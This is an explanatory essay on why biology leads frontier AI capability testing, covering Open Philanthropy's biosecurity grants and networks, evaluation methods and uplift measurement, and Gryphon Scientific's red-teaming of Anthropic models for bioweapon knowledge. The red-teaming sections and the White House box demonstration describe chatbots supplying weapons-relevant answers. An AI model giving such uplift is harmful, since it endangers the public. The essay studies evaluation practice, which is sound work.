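# Biosecurity funders and experts behind biology's priority in AI testing

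## Biology's place in AI testing and the explanation examined here

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test whether their most capable models could do serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. Biology is oddly prominent in this work. It was the first field in which leading developers treated their own models as dangerous enough to need special safeguards, and several of them have tested for it in release after release.

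One explanation for biology's priority in AI testing centres on a fairly small set of people and organisations in biosecurity, the work of preventing, detecting and responding to harmful biological events, above all deliberate misuse and laboratory accidents. A large private funder of that work is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its circle overlaps with the AI safety community and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and that has a strong strand concerned with catastrophes. According to this explanation, much of what made biology a priority came from funders, grantees, contractors and officials linked by grants, jobs or membership of these communities ("the network" below, which does not imply coordination). Critics go further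 and say the agenda sustains itself, because the same circle pays for the warnings, writes the tests and then cites the results.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm. The most common kind in biology is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions scored automatically. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, estimate that benchmarks make up around 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In the other evaluations, developers have experts probe the model at length, set it long tasks as a software agent, or test how far volunteers get with its help.

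The test's content depends on a threat model, a stated account of who would cause a harm, by what steps, and which step AI would make easier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes threat modelling, "usually in consultation with domain experts", as the groundwork for capability assessments. In one type of assessment based on a threat model, experts name a bottleneck, something that currently stops most would-be attackers, and testers check whether the AI model removes it. If the experts think the bottleneck is tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down, such as laboratory technique), questions about why an experiment failed are more useful than a textbook quiz. If the experts are wrong about the bottleneck, a high score on either is weak evidence of danger.

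So whoever writes the threat model has considerable influence over what the testers find. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) count this among the basic limits of evaluations, since evaluators can only investigate the capabilities they have thought of.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they already had, such as the internet. Measuring it requires a control group that does the same task without the model. If 30 in 100 people finish the task with the model, that is alarming if only 5 in 100 finish without it, but if 30 in 100 also finish without it, the model made no difference. A benchmark score doesn't include this comparison. A model may answer every question correctly and still add nothing to what a patient person could find with a search engine.

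Companies also differ on what to compare a model against. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI measuring help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measuring it against a baseline without generative AI. Under both baselines, help that people could now get from another company's chatbot counts as uplift. One argument for this is that it keeps the baseline from rising as models improve, but it doesn't measure what a new release adds.

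Even when a developer runs a trial with people, outsiders may struggle to interpret it. Anthropic's trial for its model Claude Opus 4 used an internet baseline of 25% and treated a fivefold improvement as one sign of significant extra risk. Taken literally, that means a score of 125%, and Ho and Berg could not tell from the published material whether the scale went that high. Publishing the scale's range would hardly create an information hazard (a risk that arises from spreading true information that could help someone cause harm), which is a legitimate reason for withholding some other details. Human trials are also rare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, found in July 2026 that none of them had run one on the flagship model under review.

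### How far ahead biology was

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of security and usage controls (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, limits the new usage controls to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Ho and Berg call the model's biological capabilities the main trigger for the stricter protections. Anthropic said that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections and was applying them as a precaution.

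OpenAI came next, under a policy with two upper levels. "High" covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that could open a new route with no ready precedent. In July 2025, in its system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for the user, OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry. It did the same for GPT-5 in August, while still only tracking cyber. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cyber in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, about seven months after it first did so in biology.

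Biology came first at the two companies whose decisions drew the most notice, but not at Google. The November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' tests side by side, reports that Anthropic's policy has no formal threshold for cyber at any safety level. Cyber therefore could not have set off ASL-3 as biology did, however good the model was at hacking. The same edition records that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning line for cyber uplift but stayed below the one for CBRN.

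Cyber has since caught up with biology and probably passed it. The 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's Mythos system finding thousands of previously unknown software flaws and writing working attacks for them without human guidance. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level because of its cyber capabilities, as explained in *Path to Astra*. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a plausible reason for cyber's speed, which is that whole cyber operations take place online and training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Laboratory work has neither advantage. This matters for the network explanation because whatever put biology first did not stop developers from moving cyber above it once models could do damage through cyberattacks.

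### Is biology the most heavily assessed domain?

People often say so, but the published counts do not settle it. METR's survey lists the threats that twelve company policies covered in December 2025, and the two 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the earlier being the July edition of *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), list which companies reported tests. Counting the entries gives this:

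| Domain | Policies that name it, December 2025 (of 12) | Companies reporting tests, July 2025 (of 7) | Companies reporting tests, November 2025 (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology or CBRN | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10, or 11 with malware | 4 | 5 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Misalignment or loss of control | 3 by name | 3 | 4 |

Biology and cyber rank equally, or nearly so, in AI testing, and both rank well above automated AI research. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also gives biology and cyber equal priority. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) organises its data around the four risks that the code prioritises: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

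Effort is hard to measure, and counting companies does not capture it. Going by the page ranges in the July edition, Anthropic gave CBRN sixteen pages of its Claude Opus 4 report and cyber seven, whereas OpenAI gave biology four pages of its o3 report and cyber eight. By November, even Anthropic's latest report had slightly more pages on cyber than on CBRN. The number of tests is also a poor guide because it depends on what counts as one test. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported about ten biology evaluations and seven sets of cyber exercises, which contained a hundred separate challenges.

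A much larger count gives a very different result. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the risk each question tests. It found 17 on CBRN capabilities and 31 on offensive cyber, compared with more than 100,000 on the tendency to make things up. The six benchmarks are general and leave out the specialised and private tests that contain nearly all the biology testing, so these counts are weak evidence about developers' priorities. A side table gives stronger evidence. Of the 23 benchmarks that five large developers cite most, one concerns weapons. It comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use it.

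Biology also got dedicated safety thresholds and reporting standards early. The Frontier Model Forum issued *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) the same month Claude Opus 4 was released. By that October, there was a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applied to recent model reports. This is consistent with biology having had more sustained attention than most domains. The claim that biology is the "most heavily assessed" domain is still an impression, because no published count breaks down developers' own tests by domain and effort, and it may no longer be true as of late 2026.

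### What a network could supply, and what else could explain it

A network can supply money, people and threat models, together or separately. Money pays for studies that a company or a government would not have funded. People bring expertise and a sense of what is urgent to the offices where they help make decisions. Threat models may spread furthest, because a company can adopt one without taking a grant or hiring anyone.

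The public record contains traces of the last two. In the November 2025 comparison, all four companies that gave any detail on their biology evaluations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) used SecureBio's tests. But outside specialists, including the security firm Irregular and Carnegie Mellon University, also worked on cyber, so the use of contractors does not by itself distinguish biology.

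Microsoft wrote in its policy that it chose its three risk areas with "the advice of both internal and external experts". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 25% for its coverage of known risks and asked for better reasons for leaving out persuasion and loss of control. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index complained more broadly of "no discussion of how risks are chosen". When companies don't explain their choice of risks, it is reasonable to investigate whether the advice they took influenced it, but the missing explanation doesn't show that it did.

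Other explanations could account for biology's priority with little or no help from the network:

- Pandemics spread by themselves, so anyone who ranks misuse by its worst case will arrive at biology, and especially at global catastrophic biological risk, meaning a biological event that could derail or destroy civilisation.
- The anthrax letters of 2001 led the US government to build up biodefence, with its own experts and its own accounts of how an attack would happen.
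- COVID-19 gave officials, engineers and the public a recent memory of what a new pathogen can do.
- Developers may simply have looked at their models' results and become worried, which is how Anthropic accounts for ASL-3: its models had improved to the point where it could not clearly rule the risk out.

These explanations can all be true at once. The last is also harder to separate from the network than it looks, because even if Anthropic used its own judgement, it was judging results from tests that SecureBio and other outside specialists had helped to write.

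### Three questions for each case

The network's grants and tests can only have caused a company's decision if they came before it. Dates are the easiest thing to check, but coming first proves little, because a good funder tries to back a field just before others notice it.

The hardest question to answer is whether the work would have happened without the network. The best available evidence is similar work done elsewhere. If governments or companies with no ties to the network ran similar tests at about the same time, the network probably affected when or how the testing was done more than whether it was done. If the work had stalled because nobody would pay for it until the network did, the case for the network's influence is much stronger.

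A study is evidence about danger only if it could have produced a reassuring result and the researchers would have published that result. In biology testing, the method itself makes a reassuring result hard to reach. Barnett and Thiergart argue that an evaluation can only establish a minimum for what a model can do. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark, then 71% in a single attempt after other researchers gave it better tooling. On that view, a model's failure on a test never shows that it is safe. Ho and Berg read biology benchmarks nearly the opposite way. They take a low score as a good sign that the model adds little risk and consider a high score ambiguous.

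The disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic applied ASL-3 on the ground that it could not rule out the risk. Under such a rule, an uninformative test has the same effect as an alarming one. A trial with a control group is more useful because it can find no difference between the groups, and researchers can state beforehand how small a difference they would accept as reassuring.

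## Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme

Open Philanthropy settled on biosecurity more than seven years before ChatGPT came out. It started as a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and in 2014 it was comparing risks that could disrupt civilisation as a whole, including pandemics, nuclear weapons, geomagnetic storms and advanced AI. The *Open Philanthropy Project update*, published on GiveWell's blog by March 2015, put biosecurity at the top of the list.

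Open Philanthropy prioritised biosecurity partly because of the danger and partly because a donor could do something useful. It thought biological risks were the most likely on its list to cause massive disruption, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". Governments spent heavily on biosecurity and private donors hardly at all, which suggested that modest grants could influence much larger public budgets. Some measures would also help against both natural outbreaks in the near term and misuse of synthetic biology later. Open Philanthropy put AI in the second tier partly because it was less clear what to fund, since few people worked on its risks and Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to that work.

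The programme's aim was broader at first than it later became. *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, Open Philanthropy's advertisement for the founding post, gives the goal as reducing major disruptions from outbreaks, "whether natural or manmade", and from biological weapons. Early spending fits that aim. In April 2015 the grantmaker helped start the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which presses for better US biodefence policy. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists a further $1.3 million for the panel after its first report. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, the grantmaker expected to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants in 2016.

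### Deliberate attack and the worst case

By 2017 the programme had narrowed its focus to global catastrophic biological risks. Claire Zabel, who worked on them at Open Philanthropy, told an audience of effective altruists that year that the programme was concerned with events that would kill or severely harm a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 influenza pandemic. Such an event could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. She saw no evidence that Ebola and Zika, though tragic, could bring down civilisation, and she did not expect the programme to concentrate on outbreaks of that size.

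She ranked deliberate attacks as the biggest source of catastrophe, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural outbreaks, which she rated low mostly because of base rates. No disease seems to have brought human civilisation close to collapse in the recent past, and she knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen driving a mammal species extinct. Modern medicine also helps. However, she noted that disease now travels around the globe and that an interdependent economy may be more fragile.

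Zabel accepted that deliberate attacks have an equally thin record, but she thought technology set them apart. Gene editing and cheaper DNA synthesis were reducing the knowledge and money an attacker would need faster than governments or norms could adapt. The ranking therefore depended much more on a forecast that barriers would fall than on any history of attacks. AI later fitted easily into this part of the reasoning, since a chatbot that gives expert advice could also lower barriers.

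Most people in biosecurity had other concerns. Zabel said that discussing events with more than a million deaths had been "kind of taboo up until very recently", and that Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people who wanted to work on them. She thought this was partly because funding was so hard to get that researchers stayed with the small attacks and outbreaks that made their work look relevant. In 2015, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank that was the programme's biggest grantee by 2017, questioned a panel of specialists and found considerable disagreement about how likely a bioterrorist attack was.

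### How neglected the worst case was

In a second talk, in 2018, Zabel said that biosecurity as a whole had far more people and funding than AI safety, but she thought the relevant question was how much of that work addressed global catastrophic biological risk. Gregory Lewis, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave rough figures for this in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement. The US government alone planned to spend around $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, compared with tens of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. Lewis adjusted for how relevant the spending was to the worst risks and put the total at about $1 billion a year, which he called a guesstimate.

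The size of that adjustment depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Lewis's rough threshold for a threat to civilisation is the death of 10% of humanity. Antibiotic resistance does not meet it, even in a worst-case projection of 100 million deaths over 35 years. COVID-19 does not meet it either. *For the Good of the Globe*, a 2024 paper on states' moral reasons to act against these risks, cites a World Health Organization figure of around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of the world's population.

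The Johns Hopkins center published a looser definition in 2017, which the same paper quotes. That definition covers any sudden and extraordinary disaster "beyond the collective capability" of governments and the private sector to control. A pandemic could meet it without endangering civilisation, so more existing public health work counts as relevant and the gap looks smaller.

### The cost-effectiveness argument

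The fullest published version of the case for the worst case came out in 2017 in the Johns Hopkins center's journal, *Health Security*, in a special issue on these risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, compared the price of preventing deaths in events of different sizes with this formula:

cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R)

C is the money spent, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each event, and R is the share of the risk that the spending removes. They set C at $250 billion, a rough price for bringing the world's health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. For disasters that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people, they assumed one event per century and a 20% reduction in risk. At 50 life-years lost per death, the cost is between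 $250,000 and $2.5 million per life-year saved.

They assumed a reduction of only 1% in the risk of human extinction, because an attacker would probably design a weapon meant to cause extinction to overcome medical defences. But they put the loss from extinction at about 10^16 life-years, counting a population of ten billion for the next 1.6 million years. With survey estimates that put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.05% and 2%, the cost falls to between 12.5 cents and $5 per life-year.

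Nearly all of that advantage comes from counting people who do not exist yet. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied a 5% discount rate, which largely excludes distant generations, the survey-based cost per life-year rose to between $1,300 and $52,000. Their two more conservative models of the risk gave costs from $190,000 to $16 million, and they conceded that ordinary healthcare is better value at those costs. They still thought a biosecurity budget should favour the worst case. This seems right if the alternative is preventing small incidents, at $25 million or more per life-year. It is much less clear if the alternative is preventing disasters that kill tens of thousands, because the cost range for those disasters overlaps with the range for the worst case.

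The probabilities are also uncertain, because they come from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned that the answers were probably "highly subjective and unreliable", and Lewis knew of no other attempt to ask experts the question. Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the paper, spent five years at the Future of Humanity Institute before leading Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, according to the grantmaker's page *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. The paper and the programme therefore shouldn't count as two independent judgements that the worst case deserves priority.

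### The objection about present suffering

Some biosecurity specialists thought this focus was a mistake. Zabel reported in 2018 that sceptics feared money and attention would be diverted from people "who are really suffering right now" to speculative concerns that might come to nothing. She called their intuition very reasonable.

Lewis favoured the catastrophic focus but had the impression that experts were substantially sceptical about the likelihood of events on this scale. The figures from Millett and Snyder-Beattie also give the sceptics some support. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now and accepts the conservative models should spend on health first.

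The usual reply is that few other funders supported work on the worst cases. Zabel pointed to measures useful only in an extreme emergency, such as some antiviral drugs, which people working on everyday problems have little reason to develop. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors from a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, makes a similar argument and quotes a former senior US policymaker: "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded." An anonymous remark in a guide for philanthropists is not strong evidence, but it agrees with what Open Philanthropy found when it looked for people to fund.

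There is little sign that the programme took money from the poor or the sick. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than 140 grants, worth over $260 million, over the programme's whole history. In 2026 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together made a single grant of $276 million for malaria nets. It is harder to rule out that the programme diverted attention from other diseases, because biosecurity is a small profession and an expert who spends a year on extinction scenarios can't spend that year on influenza.

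Both the objection and the claim that the worst case is neglected depend on how much ordinary preparedness also protects against catastrophes. If the overlap is large, money for catastrophes also protects against common outbreaks, which weakens the objection. But the billions that governments already spend would then protect against catastrophes too, so the worst case would be less neglected. If the overlap is small, the worst case is neglected, and work on it competes with ordinary preparedness for money and staff. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a small overlap in their figures of 20% and 1%. In 2017 Zabel called the extent of the overlap "somewhat of an open question".

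### Where the money went

In practice the programme funded work on both catastrophic risks and general preparedness. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains the reasons for a three-year grant of $16 million to the center. The center planned to spend about a third of its funding and staff time on catastrophic risks and two thirds on general preparedness. Open Philanthropy thought this reasonable because systems for detecting outbreaks and distributing medicines matter for both. It also noted that the center gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did, but was "open to receiving ongoing input".

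The center, founded in 1998, worked on bioterrorism before Open Philanthropy funded it. In 2005 it had former senior officials play heads of state in an exercise about a smallpox attack. The grant expanded the center's capacity. Open Philanthropy expected its annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million, and wanted it to depend less on government contracts so that it could speak more candidly. On those figures, though, about two thirds of the new budget would come from a single private donor.

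The other main early grantee was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security. Jaime Yassif, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for biosecurity, investigated the first grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative*. A second grant followed in November 2018, which Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative* describes as support for projects on global catastrophic biological risks. NTI then announced that Yassif was joining its staff to do work that the new grant would fund.

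These are the largest grants to the two organisations, with a few smaller ones:

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Johns Hopkins | $2,744,000 | Fellowship for emerging leaders | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins | $16,000,000 | General support and catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2017 | NTI | $6,000,000 | Biosecurity programme | Open Philanthropy |
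| November 2018 | NTI | $1,904,942 | Catastrophic risks, including threats from states | Good Ventures |
| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins | $20,192,755 | Policy research, advocacy and the fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2020 | NTI | $8,000,000 | Biosecurity programme | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2020 | NTI | $500,000 | COVID-19 work | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2021 | NTI | $1,250,000 | Catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
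| After December 2021 | NTI | $7,831,500 | Gene synthesis safeguards, weapons controls and field-building | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | Johns Hopkins | $10,000,000 | Biosecurity and catastrophic pandemics | Open Philanthropy |

The dates for NTI from 2020 onwards are inferred from the order in which the grantmaker mentions its earlier support. The 2019 award to Johns Hopkins was initially $19.5 million, the figure given in Good Ventures' *CHS*, and was later increased.

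The grants in the table add up to about $49 million for Johns Hopkins and $25 million for NTI, together over a quarter of the programme's listed total. Other recipients include Gryphon Scientific, SecureBio and RAND, whose work deals more directly with AI models. Spending is also accelerating. Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026 alone.

Other philanthropies with similar priorities also funded biosecurity, though the known sums are smaller. According to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, Sentinel Bio, a specialist biosecurity funder, advised a donor to give the Johns Hopkins center $1,076,000 in general support. Founders Pledge, which mostly directs other people's money, recommends NTI's biosecurity team. It has also recommended SecureBio, hoping that unrestricted funding would expand work there on the misuse of large language models. The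 FTX Future Fund, whose money came from the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, listed biological risk among its interests but had operated for less than a year when the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

These funders did not reach their views independently. Snyder-Beattie reviewed the Founders Pledge guide as an outside expert, as did Joshua Monrad of Effective Giving, another philanthropic organisation with a biosecurity programme. Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* recommends a group that NTI had incubated, partly because of the leadership of Piers Millett, Snyder-Beattie's co-author in 2017. When several of these organisations endorse the same project, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent endorsements would be.

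### Bringing people into the field

Funding could achieve little without people to do the work. Zabel said in 2017 that biosecurity had lacked funding for so long that many people had left the field and young people struggled to enter it. She wanted more effective altruists to join because they were comfortable setting explicit priorities and cared about the far future. She also wanted people who were willing to leave some of their findings unpublished.

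Open Philanthropy then began to pay for graduate study and internships. It had accepted six people by the time of Zabel's 2018 talk. The stated aim was to help people enter the field sooner and with less financial pressure if they were "relatively value aligned with our view on biosecurity" and cared about global catastrophic biological risks in particular.

A funder that selects newcomers partly because they agree with it will gradually change what the average expert in the field believes, and may later take that average as confirmation of its own views. Six people could hardly have this effect by themselves. Zabel was also wary of the scheme's influence, worrying about "over-pushing a career path" that nobody yet understood well, and she did not know whether a lack of money was what kept people out.

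Larger sums for training went through Johns Hopkins, which already had a fellowship, the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, when Open Philanthropy began to support it in 2016. Snyder-Beattie is an alumnus. Open Philanthropy later funded the center's Health Security Scholars, a program for early-career professionals, with grants of $381,220 and, in 2024, $86,981. Although the same donor was paying, these fellowships could reach people with a wider range of views because an established institution ran them.

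Few people worked on catastrophic biological risks, so the same names recur. In the profile, Lewis thanks Zabel, Yassif, Snyder-Beattie and Chris Bakerlee, among others, and Bakerlee now works on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. People also took ideas with them when they moved between organisations. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), written at NTI, defined global catastrophic biological risks in much the same terms as Zabel had in 2018.

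The field extended beyond this circle. The newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) covers sixteen organisations, including the international vaccine partnership CEPI and the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

### Biosecurity and AI safety under one roof

At Open Philanthropy, AI safety soon outgrew biosecurity, although it had ranked lower in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million. That is nearly two thirds of the total the biosecurity programme lists for its entire existence.

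The two programmes have long shared staff. Zabel, whose job covered catastrophic risks in general, spent about half her time on biosecurity in 2018. Emily Oehlsen now leads both areas. She worked at DeepMind before joining the grantmaker in 2021, according to Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen*. When the same managers decide on both budgets, a project on AI and biology clearly falls within their remit, and they will hear about it early.

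But the staff saw biology and AI as different problems. Zabel told her 2017 audience that biology posed a smaller risk to the long-term future than AI. The danger in biology came mainly from people with bad intentions, while in AI it could come from well-meaning researchers. A few laboratories had most of the capability in AI, whereas millions of people might one day be able to do serious damage with biology.

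That last possibility is close to the threat model behind many AI tests, in which a model gives a poorly trained person an expert's abilities. It was only one of the programme's concerns. Zabel listed states first among possible attackers, then small groups and individuals, and the 2018 grant to NTI was largely for work on the Biological Weapons Convention and threats from powerful actors. Developers who tested whether their models could help novices focused on the threat that a chatbot seemed most likely to change.

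When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Johns Hopkins had received about $39 million from the programme and NTI at least $17 million. Both had staff working on catastrophic risks, and the fellowships had been bringing people into the field for years. This work began early enough to influence how AI developers thought about biology, though that does not seem to have been its purpose. In 2017, an audience member asked what someone trained in machine learning could contribute to biosecurity, and Zabel answered, "I don't know. I've never seen anyone try." By 2026, Coefficient Giving was inviting proposals on the grounds that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop.

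## Gryphon Scientific's tests for Anthropic and OpenAI

In early 2023, Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific, a commercial consultancy in Takoma Park, Maryland, for specialists to test its models for biological risk. The firm had advised on health, safety and security since 2005, according to Deloitte, which later bought it. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, was a biochemist who had worked in Iraq as a United Nations weapons inspector. The US government had paid the firm for advice on biological threats years before AI companies did.

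### Federal work before AI

Gryphon's best-known federal job concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, usually to understand it better or help develop vaccines. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for some of these experiments. In March 2015 the National Institutes of Health gave Gryphon a $1.1 million contract to assess their risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota (*GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*). Gryphon delivered a 1,001-page report that December. The institutes commissioned the study to inform the deliberations of the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2016).

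Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, a biodefence website's archive of the firm's work, lists four components of the study: laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against laboratories, the benefits of the research, and the misuse of information that researchers publish. The work on misuse was good preparation for the questions AI companies would ask later, because working out what a hostile reader could do with a scientific paper is much like working out what one could do with a chatbot's answers.

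Gryphon's researchers also worried that biological weapons were becoming easier to make. In 2019 they published an analysis in *Nature Biotechnology* of how long new biotechnologies take to come within reach of people with little money or training. They estimated that it takes less than four and a half years from discovery, and thought it could take less than three and a half by about 2030. Claire Zabel had made a similar forecast at Open Philanthropy in 2017. Open Philanthropy's $2 million grant to Gryphon came in 2020, after both forecasts, so it can't explain why they agreed.

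### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The 2020 grant ran for three years from May and paid for experiments on laboratory safety. Good Ventures' *Gryphon Scientific* (2020) describes the aim as reducing the probability of catastrophic accidents and does not mention AI.

Gryphon had wanted this research for some time. In the gain-of-function study, it could give only relative risks, not absolute ones, because it lacked so much data on accidents. In 2019 Casagrande argued in a paper for CSIS that $10 million a year in federal money would pay for the most important research. At an event held by Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, he estimated that the United States had spent much less than $1 million on biosafety experiments in the previous twenty years. If he is right, this one grant was more than twice that total. Some of the grant went to laboratories in low- and middle-income countries,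 where staff repeated tedious procedures hundreds of times to see how often rare mistakes happen.

Open Philanthropy also recommended a total of $1,391,169 for projects that estimated the likelihood of biological threats, especially from historical data. Gryphon received an unstated share, and the other recipients included Arizona State University and several independent researchers. Large biological attacks have been so rare that estimates based on historical data could be low, so these projects would have been a risky choice for a funder that only wanted alarming answers.

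Neither award was for testing AI models. The biosafety grant was due to end around May 2023, so it overlapped with Gryphon's first months of work for Anthropic. It may have helped the firm keep scientists who worked on both projects, but that would be a much weaker form of influence than paying for the tests.

### Anthropic's red-teaming in 2023

Anthropic said in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (26 July 2023) that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months red-teaming its model, which means probing it as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that applied to the public version.

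Anthropic did not name the experts. In November 2023, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* identified their firm as Gryphon. The next month, Rocco Casagrande told a Senate forum on AI that Anthropic had approached his company, which had been working with AI developers since February (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, 2023).

He also gave the fullest public description of the method. Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about knowledge an attacker would need at each stage of making and using a biological weapon. The testers asked each question at least ten times because a language model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

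The testers then looked at how fast the models were improving. They asked more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, of versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and the simulated older models did significantly worse. Casagrande thought a study a year earlier would probably have found the risk to be low, and that by the following year models might be able to truly help an attacker.

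Anthropic reported that models without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone, and could let people do things they otherwise couldn't. It called these effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" and thought the danger might become real in two to three years. It withheld the details because it considered them highly sensitive, so outsiders cannot inspect the evidence.

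The comparison with the internet had little support because the exercise had no control group. Casagrande acknowledged that the exercise could not show whether a search engine or a library would have helped an attacker just as much. Anthropic said it still wanted to test that comparison, and it later ran controlled trials of the kind discussed in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The claim about growth had better support because newer and older models answered the same questions. But better answers make an attack easier only if a lack of knowledge is what limits the attacker.

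The forecast of two to three years from July 2023 meant mid-2025 to mid-2026, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 slightly before that period began. The timing seems to fit the forecast, but Anthropic made both the forecast and the decision to activate ASL-3, which it called a precaution.

Anthropic then hired Gryphon for a second project, on which kinds of misuse its models should be trained not to assist. Gryphon held workshops with more than twenty biosecurity experts, who described the scenarios that worried them most and the gaps in knowledge that currently hold attackers back. This probably gave Gryphon more influence than the 150 hours of testing did, because the experts were choosing which dangers to consider. Their list was broader than Open Philanthropy's focus on events that could threaten civilisation, and included damage to ecosystems and to the biotechnology economy.

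Some specialists doubted that chatbots mattered much. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that each stage of a weapons project needs different, highly trained people with hands-on skills that a model cannot replicate. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that virologists still could not reliably predict the effects of new strains of COVID-19, even after intense study. Montague made this sceptical argument even though his employer was one of Open Philanthropy's largest biosecurity grantees.

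### The White House briefing

Casagrande also went to the White House to brief officials on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) says he brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the visit to spring 2023, while Gryphon's work for Anthropic was still under way.

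The box was a good way to get officials' attention, but weak evidence of uplift. Casagrande was an expert, so the demonstration did not show what a novice could have done with the same chatbot. It also did not show whether Casagrande could have found the same information without AI, or test the laboratory skill needed to assemble the ingredients correctly, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers so important.

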